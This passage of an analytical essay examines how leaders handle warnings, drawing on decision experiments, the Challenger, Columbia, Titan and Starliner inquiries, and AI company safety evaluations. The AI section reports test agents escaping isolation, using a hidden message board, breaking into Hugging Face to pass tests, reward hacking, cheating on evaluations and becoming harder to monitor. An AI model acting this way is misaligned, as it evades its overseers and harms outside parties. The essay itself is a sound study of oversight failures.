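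*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, which Nemeth published with other colleagues in the same year, found that hearing a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. This supports Betts's fear that the practice makes a group more confident without making it more open-minded.

These results do not necessarily contradict Schwenk's. Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth and her colleagues compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. An appointed critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. The outcomes they measured also differ, and a group that thinks of more solutions does not necessarily choose a better one.

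Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members had initially preferred the same option, while in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers observed whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported their preference. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did, partly because it made the group less confident.

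This is the most useful of these experiments for understanding warnings, because it measures what a group chooses to find out. A critic who can only argue from the existing evidence cannot make up for a decision not to collect more, like Israel's over Gaza. An organisation cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, so it can only make sure that people who already disagree take part in the decision.

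### How far the results apply to leaders in a crisis

The participants in these experiments were students, local politicians, managers and mid-career officers, not national leaders dealing with a crisis. Senior leaders have more experience and have been through a long selection process, so they might make fewer elementary errors.

The available comparisons give little support to that expectation. Friedman gave one of his surveys to 775 people recruited online, who were about as overconfident as the officials. The Danish councillors and citizens were biased to a similar degree. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and the general public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Experiments on students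 are therefore better evidence about leaders than they may appear, at least for basic habits of reasoning. But the politicians resisted correction more strongly, so a remedy that works on the public may fail on people in office.

Experiments can recruit real politicians more easily than they can reproduce the conditions of a crisis. Leaders in a crisis have staff who check their reasoning, which may remove some of the errors that appear in a quick survey, but those staff may also share the leader's belief or decide what the leader sees. Time pressure and fatigue probably make errors more likely. Many of the councillors misread a small, clear table even though they were competent, so clear information does not guarantee that a leader will understand it. This supports the explanation that preconceptions can make leaders miss warnings, but it does not show how often they cause real warnings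 to fail, because the experimenters deliberately made the evidence clear and most leaders have less clear evidence.

The experiments differ from real crises most in their stakes. A Danish councillor lost nothing by admitting that the private school was better, and a participant who cancelled an imaginary project did not have to dismiss its staff. Zelensky had to weigh the risk of invasion against the collapse of his economy. Higher stakes might make leaders examine a warning more carefully, or give them a stronger motive to disbelieve it. None of these experiments measured which effect is larger, so we should not use their percentages to estimate how often leaders in a crisis dismiss sound warnings.

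## Accident inquiries: when engineers objected

In engineering accidents, unlike in most of the experiments, lives and careers were at stake when people gave and received warnings. Investigators can also use wreckage and laboratory tests to find out whether the fault a specialist warned about was real, though not how confident anyone should have been about it beforehand.

### The night before Challenger

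On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber rings called O-rings should have sealed the gap. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle contributed to it.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had feared such a leak. The day before the launch, they learned that the temperature in Florida would fall well below freezing overnight. On a conference call with NASA that evening, they recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, when soot had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint on each booster. The forecast for the launch was 26°F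 (−3°C).

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber is stiff and might move into the gap too slowly. He later compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When someone on the call asked him to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot.

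George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

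Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

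Lund told the Presidential Commission that the usual roles had switched. Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its managers tried unsuccessfully to prove that the boosters would fail. In the decision model's terms, they had raised the action threshold for stopping a launch almost to certainty. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the threshold should be a probability of failure of about one in a thousand. Nobody had to adopt a permanent 53°F rule that night, though Mulloy was right that one would have serious drawbacks. In an earlier call that evening, Thiokol had suggested only that NASA wait until noon or the afternoon.

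### Who heard the objection

Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, kept the dispute inside Marshall. Late that night they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-rings a matter for his own level and thought Thiokol's new recommendation had settled it. William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch. He also saw the company's signed approval, and told nobody above him. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters all testified that they had not known of the objection.

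The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director agreed, but it would have been hard for him to say otherwise after seven deaths. Another of the commission's findings gives some reason to doubt this conclusion. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters in detail on damage to the seals. Their paper described the seals as critical but judged it safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks, and the flights continued. The commission considered the history in that briefing serious enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Headquarters had already accepted a reassuring account of the same danger, although it had never heard engineers recommend against a launch.

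### How damage became normal

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the metal joint opened slightly instead of closing, and the Marshall engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned away part of a ring. Engineers later worked out how much of a ring could burn away before the seal failed, and managers accepted damage below that limit. From July 1985 the problem formally barred launches, but Mulloy waived this constraint for six flights in a row.

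Several engineers had stopped accepting this before January 1986. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the repair team's obstacles with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking the problem, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Presidential Commission that he did it "because I was asked to do it". Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a clerical error.

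The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to worry less about the next flight. A safe return is only weak evidence of safety. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of completing 24 flights safely would still have been 29%.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of these decisions, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly broke safety rules. She then examined the three most controversial violations the commission had identified and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct.

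She calls what happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to regard as normal something that outsiders would see as a departure from safe practice. This shared preconception grows out of the organisation's own experience, much as Kam's analysts grew used to troop movements. The engineers had shared it. Boisjoly testified that one of the charts he presented on the last evening had originally explained why it was acceptable to keep flying.

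Vaughan's account explains the years of flights with damaged seals better than it explains the evening before the launch, when the engineers no longer regarded the danger as normal and their managers overruled them. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Hardy's remark had made much difference to him, but Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed. Lund's testimony is consistent with both sincere reconsideration and a response to pressure, since a manager can do both at once.

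### The missing graph

NASA and Thiokol did discuss temperature that evening, but they compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

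If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blames the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* he argues that none of the 13 charts prepared for the call showed damage against temperature for every flight, and that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a graph that did. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not know the temperatures for all the flights, although they had tried to find out. They add that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. On the January 1985 flight, the air was 64°F and the O-rings were 53°F. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but if he and his co-authors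 are right about the missing temperatures, the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph that evening.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 launches before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure. They put it at at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F (16°C). On those figures, waiting for warmer weather was worthwhile unless the delay would do more than a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle.

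The statisticians knew about the accident, but the engineers had identified temperature as the danger before it happened, so the focus on temperature did not depend on hindsight. The exact percentage is less certain because no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, and the estimate extends the trend 22 degrees beyond the data. Even a much smaller risk would have justified waiting a few hours.

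NASA had little interest in such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Yet NASA officials rejected the engineers' case partly because it lacked numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, they said the data "didn't hold together".

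A complete graph would have answered that complaint, but it might not have stopped the launch. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in another of the booster's joints, although the latest model had predicted at most 0.070. Marshall attributed this to the way technicians had tested the joint for leaks, so it changed the test and kept flying. Managers who explained away that result could also have explained away Tufte's graph, so he is too confident about its effect.

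Challenger therefore supports parts of both explanations. The evidence presented on the call was incomplete, and a manager who saw only that evidence could reasonably have doubted that cold was the cause. But records that would have made the evidence much stronger already existed, and the managers had little reason to look for them because they believed the damage was familiar.

### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

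On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam about the size of a suitcase broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the film did not show what damage the foam had done. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a panel from the front edge of a shuttle wing, and it tore a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across.

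The engineers assessing the damage wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, identified three separate requests for such pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who needed them but found nobody with a formal requirement. NASA then withdrew its request to the military. Ham had not asked the leaders of the assessment team, who believed they had to demonstrate a mandatory need. They could hardly do that without the pictures, which they wanted in order to find out how bad the damage was.

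Foam had come off the tank on most of the flights for which NASA had photographs. It had damaged the shuttles' heat-resistant tiles, which technicians repaired after landing. Managers had come to see foam as a maintenance problem, as their predecessors had come to see burned O-rings as an acceptable risk. Ham also said that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. If foam was harmless and nobody could repair the wing, the pictures had no value. As in the decision model, managers who initially thought the danger was low had no reason to order the test that might have corrected their estimate.

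The second belief was also untested. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had found the hole early in the flight. The study found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, already being prepared for its own mission, would have been risky but feasible. A repair in orbit was also conceivable, though less certain to work.

The assessment team had to rely on a computer model designed for much smaller pieces of debris. The model predicted severe damage to the tiles, but engineers discounted the result because they knew the model tended to exaggerate. On 24 January managers heard that the strike did not endanger the flight, but the uncertainties behind this conclusion received little attention. The assessment rested on poor information partly because managers had not pursued the pictures, although nobody can be sure that the pictures would have shown the hole.

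*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* recounts that in 1988, years before the loss of Columbia, NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts told a risk analyst they were worried about the tiles in the shuttle's heat shield. Their concern was well founded, but the hole that destroyed Columbia was probably in one of the carbon panels along the front of the wing, not in the tiles.

### Titan

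In the two shuttle accidents, managers stopped or softened the engineers' concerns before they reached the top. At OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, the chief executive, Stockton Rush, heard the objection himself. He had built a submersible, Titan, with a hull of carbon fibre, which tends to fail with less visible warning than the metals normally used at such depths. Titan imploded during a dive on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

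David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan in January 2018. He objected that nobody had scanned the hull for flaws and that the manufacturer had rated the viewing window for only about a third of the Titanic's depth. OceanGate dismissed him and later sued him after he complained to a federal agency. At a public hearing in 2024, he testified that he had warned Rush that Titan was unsafe and that an accident was "inevitable" (Michigan Public, 2025).

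Rush believed that acoustic sensors monitoring the hull would detect damage in time for the pilot to surface. Lochridge replied that they might give only milliseconds of warning. OceanGate could have investigated the disagreement by scanning the hull, testing more models of it to destruction or asking an independent body to certify the design. Rush refused certification because he regarded it as an obstacle to innovation.

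Lochridge had examined an earlier hull than the one that imploded. OceanGate found a crack in that earlier hull in 2019 and built a second, which reached the Titanic several times in 2021 and 2022. His warning therefore applied less directly to the second hull. But the crack showed that his general concern about the material was sound, and the successful dives did little to disprove it, because repeated loading can weaken a hull even when it survives each dive.

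OceanGate got better information in July 2022, when the crew heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced. On later dives, the sensors recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure. Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame, and the company kept diving. He had earlier cited the sensors as a reason not to worry, but he did not act on their warning. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the investigation's findings. According to PortNews's summary, OceanGate had not investigated the anomalies from earlier dives, and had stored Titan in the off-season in conditions that probably weakened the hull.

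The report singled out Rush as a major reason for the disaster. According to Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, the report found that people had warned him repeatedly. Rush died in the implosion and could not answer. Some of the former employees who testified had been in dispute with his company, but the evidence of the crack, the bang and the sensor data does not depend on their testimony.

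Of these accidents, Titan fits the preconception explanation best. Rush, the company's leader, received a specialist's warning years in advance, had ways to check it, and later had measurements that supported it. He piloted the last dive himself, so he probably did not secretly agree with his critics. But he may have had a financial motive for his confidence, because admitting that the hull was unsafe would have ended the business.

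The board also described a workplace in which managers suppressed safety concerns. After OceanGate dismissed Lochridge, other employees had good reason to keep quiet.

### Starliner

In June 2024 the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five of its small steering thrusters failed on the approach, though four recovered. Helium also leaked from the system that pressurises the thrusters. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test in 2022, and engineers had found one of the helium leaks before the 2024 launch. NASA and Boeing had judged both problems manageable.

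After the capsule docked, NASA treated the warning differently. Engineers examined the flight data and fired a similar thruster on the ground in New Mexico. The tests suggested that heat was deforming a seal and restricting the flow of propellant, but NASA could not confidently predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home. Boeing maintained that the capsule could return the crew safely. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back without its crew, and Bill Nelson, the agency's head, cited Challenger and Columbia when he announced the decision.

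NASA had reversed the burden of proof that Lund described in 1986, so nobody had to prove that the thrusters would fail. NASA also had a safe alternative, because the astronauts could wait aboard the station for a SpaceX capsule. Waiting stretched a mission planned for eight to 14 days until March 2025, but the delay did far less harm than losing the astronauts would have. Challenger's managers could also have waited with little harm, but Columbia's crew would have had only dangerous options once there was a hole in the shuttle's wing.

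Starliner landed safely without its crew in September 2024, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. The safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious, just as the 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger did not show that the O-rings were sound.

The warning was only partly heeded, because it came too late to stop the astronauts flying in a capsule with known faults. In February 2025 NASA set up an independent team to investigate the technical, organisational and cultural causes of the problems. A year later it published the team's report and classed the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category of accident. According to Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026), the report described leadership failures, breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership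 Changes Coming* reproduces a statement in which Boeing said it had already made cultural changes in line with the findings.

An agency that publishes such criticism of itself is usually credible, but NASA's head by then, Jared Isaacman, was new and had little to lose by faulting decisions made before he arrived. By 2024 NASA had formal procedures for dissent, which the shuttle engineers had lacked. The Starliner case suggests that an organisation can reach a cautious decision even when people handle the disagreement badly, at least if it has time to run tests and another way to bring the crew home.

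### Objections that proved unfounded

The inquiries into the shuttles and Titan, like most disaster inquiries, seldom counted objections about dangers that did not materialise. Challenger is a partial exception, because the commission recorded other objections to the same launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, thought ice on the pad made the launch unsafe. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, argued for a delay because of the seals, the ice, and seas too rough for the recovery ships. Only the seals caused the accident. The concern about ice may still have been reasonable, but a manager who heard all these objections did not know in advance which one would matter.

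If the statisticians' estimate for Challenger is roughly right, most launches at that temperature would have succeeded. After a safe flight, Boisjoly's colleagues might have remembered him for nearly grounding the shuttle until April, and no commission would have asked for his charts. A count of objections that "proved wrong" would therefore include many sound ones.

Vaughan came closest to a fair record, because she reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, including those that preceded safe flights. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. Its recommendation against launching was therefore strong evidence of danger, even without the numbers that NASA's managers demanded.

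## AI companies: reported cases of dissenting safety evaluations

Companies that build advanced AI test each new system, or model, before releasing it, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. An evaluator who objects usually threatens the release schedule, much as the shuttle engineers threatened the launch schedule, and a rival may be about to release something similar. Most known cases concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and others Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. The evidence comes largely from the companies themselves and from journalists with unnamed sources, so it is much thinner than the record of the shuttle accidents.

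### A week to test GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to use its new procedure for testing models for catastrophic dangers. Testers squeezed the work into a single week despite employees' complaints, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. The Post cited three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process."

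These employees objected to the conditions of the test. They were not warning that GPT-4o was dangerous, and many expected it to pass. A hurried test is more likely to miss a danger, so passing it is weaker evidence of safety.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough but that this was "just not the best way to do it". In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

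The fallback plan is evidence that leaders had not decided to launch regardless of the test results. It made stopping much less disruptive, so they could have stopped on a modest suspicion. But the advisers who reviewed the results also had little time, which made it less likely that anyone would notice a subtle problem.

Neither of the two main explanations fits this case well. The leaders had no specific warning to dismiss, and they limited the time for gathering evidence before there was any to judge. They may have thought the model was harmless, as their staff did, or cared more about the launch date. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned days after the launch and complained about priorities rather than a mistaken belief, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

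### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days and explained its decision to launch it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The standard tests had looked good, and a trial on a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

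The explanation that leaders had poor information has a lot of support here. The testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. If a company held back every update whose tone seemed odd to someone, it would hold back many good ones.

However, the favourable numbers were poor evidence too. People may approve of a model because it helps them more or because it flatters them more, so their approval could not show which. OpenAI weighed a vague sign of trouble against figures that had almost no bearing on it. The figures probably seemed stronger because they were numerical, and the same preference for numbers left NASA's managers unimpressed by Boisjoly.

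OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk before, so the company was partly responsible for the gap in the evidence. But it could withdraw the update quickly, which made launching with some doubt less reckless than if the danger had been irreversible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had put them in an isolated computer environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them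 pass the tests.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, using it as an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
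| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software store | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | The next day OpenAI connected it with the break-in and told Hugging Face |

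The alert of 27 June was ambiguous because the agents' task was to hack, so the responders could expect signs of hacking inside the test environment. The internet access in May was harder to dismiss, because the isolation was meant to prevent it. By 5 July the responders also knew that agents had taken over an internal service. They fixed the flaws they had found, but the agents got out through another flaw.

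OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet an internal team had seen agents using the board about six weeks earlier, and responders had identified it on 27 June. In Ikani's terms, the warning failed at the process stage as well as at analysis. One team knew in late May that the models were reaching the internet, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes more broadly that OpenAI knew. As in August 2001, evidence held within the organisation had not reached the people who needed it.

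OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). But nobody outside the company has published a review of how it handled those signals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. By then, staff had already noticed all three early signs. Investigators would also need to know why the on-call staff let the test of 27 June continue. If they thought the isolation would hold whatever the agents did, a preconception contributed to the failure. But if they had seen many such alerts come to nothing, they were making a reasonable inference from poor information.

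### The emails about monitoring

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) reported that top executives had also received a more general warning months before the break-in. Two employees had emailed them, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

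The employees were warning about the conditions of testing rather than any model's score, so they could make their case without showing that a particular model was dangerous. They only had to show that OpenAI might not notice if one was. Better monitoring would have improved the evidence for every later decision, much as photographs of Columbia's wing would have given NASA better evidence.

OpenAI's own report supports the two employees. The company says the automated safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it was not using them in these tests. Still, more monitoring might not have been enough, because a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

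The executives reportedly answered with a commercial reason. This does not fit the information explanation, because they did not say that the concern was vague or mistaken. It does not clearly fit the preconception explanation either, because they did not say that the models were harmless. In the decision model, they resemble leader D, who set a high threshold.

A preconception could still have influenced that answer. Someone who assumes the test environment is sealed will see little need to watch what happens inside it, and will think a release date is reason enough to hurry. OpenAI later conceded that the break-in showed it could not rely on isolation alone, but the emails reported so far do not show whether the executives had assumed the environment was sealed.

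The New York Times saw the messages, which are much better evidence than later recollections, but it quotes none of the emails and does not name the executives who replied to them. The newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

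### Warnings from outsiders

The newspaper also reports how OpenAI handled warnings about ordinary security flaws. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. According to Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, the report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

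The researchers had shown Stuckey a working method, so poor information does not explain his first reaction. One of the researchers said, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Participants in Nuijten and colleagues' experiment likewise discounted an auditor presented as an opponent. Wardle's case may have a more ordinary explanation. Companies that invite the public to report flaws probably receive many worthless reports, and a personal contact gives them a reason to read a particular report sooner.

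In February 2026 safety experts outside OpenAI also said that it had broken its own safety policy by leaving out safeguards required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a high risk for hacking. They were meant to catch a model that deceived its developers or worked against them. OpenAI replied that the policy required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that one critic, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, raised the matter again after July, saying that the models that hacked Hugging Face clearly could work independently for long periods.

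The break-in shows that the danger the safeguards were meant to address was real, and that it came within about five months of the February dispute. It does not prove that the critics were right at the time, because it involved later and more capable models. The two sides had also argued more about what the policy meant than about what the model could do.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team sent a message to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. They feared that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons. The model was days from release, and Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek first reported the episode in May 2025.

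Members of Anthropic's testing team were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They tested the model in a hotel room with outside biosecurity specialists, while Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the company on schedule. Amodei recalls answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." He told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little later than planned.

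The same staff who had raised the alarm proposed rushing the test. The leader asked for better evidence, even though this might have given him a reason to stop the release. He called the delay "painful", but it was short, and a test that could settle the question was available.

Judged only by the outcome, this was a false alarm, and Betts would expect people to give the next alarm less weight. That does not seem to have happened. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, after finding that it was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Perrigo describes the decision in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The safety team had been wrong about one model, but the danger they described arose about three months later.

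The story flatters Amodei, and much of it comes from him. Later reporting on the company has depended on similar access, and a company has little reason to tell a visiting reporter about a warning it ignored. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes three days at Anthropic's headquarters and nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers.

Amodei's staff had warned him of a specific harm, whereas OpenAI's staff had complained in general that they needed more time. Because the warnings differed as well as the leaders, the contrast between Amodei's decision and OpenAI's hurried test of GPT-4o does not show that he was more receptive.

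### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

By then the company's leaders had strong reasons to listen. In July the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). On the same day more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, published a letter appealing to the US government. On 20 September a model in training got past new safeguards and reached the internet. When OpenAI reviewed its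 records, it found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed.

The decision is ambiguous in the same way as the successes that Bar-Joseph and McDermott describe. OpenAI's leaders may have become more receptive, or the evidence may have become too strong to set aside. Stopping had also become less harmful to the company relative to carrying on, because another incident would have badly damaged its reputation. OpenAI had just begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, so it still had a new model to sell.

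Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm, because the public will see nothing whether the company's researchers were right or wrong.

### What the tests can show

Tests of AI models can be very poor evidence, so leaders who discount an evaluator's objection are not necessarily protecting a belief. METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face incident, also estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the tasks. The estimate is lowest if all cheating counts as failure and highest if it all counts as success.

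These figures differ by a factor of about 25. If a company had decided to add safeguards once a model could do a week's work, or 40 hours, one way of scoring would put this model well below that threshold and the other far above it. A leader would have been right to call this evidence inconclusive. METR did not consider the figures robust, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model cheated so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

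But the cheating was also a warning. The result was weak evidence of how long the model could work, but much better evidence of what it might do when a task was hard. A few weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, also to do well in a test. Even so, nobody could have predicted a break-in from the cheating alone, because OpenAI describes this sort of cheating as a common problem, and most of it harms no outside company.

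Training may have caused some of the cheating. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program used a security flaw to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward for succeeding. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the agent was getting better at programming.

A second source of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which people or other programs can read for signs of trouble. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's full reasoning flags 90% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones. When it does not flag a run, the odds that the run is dangerous fall to about a tenth of what they were. If the model reveals so little that the monitor flags only half of the dangerous runs, the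 same result only cuts the odds by about half.

Companies' risk thresholds can also be unclear. OpenAI's highest category of hacking risk, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In July several safety experts thought that the models in the Hugging Face incident had already reached it. Johnson agreed but told Nolan that the wording was open to dispute, because the flaws the models had used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI first judged that Astra might be Critical, and after more tests its *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September 2026 that the model was Critical. Leaders who refused to consider unwelcome evidence would not have published that conclusion, though the July incident had made it harder to say anything else.

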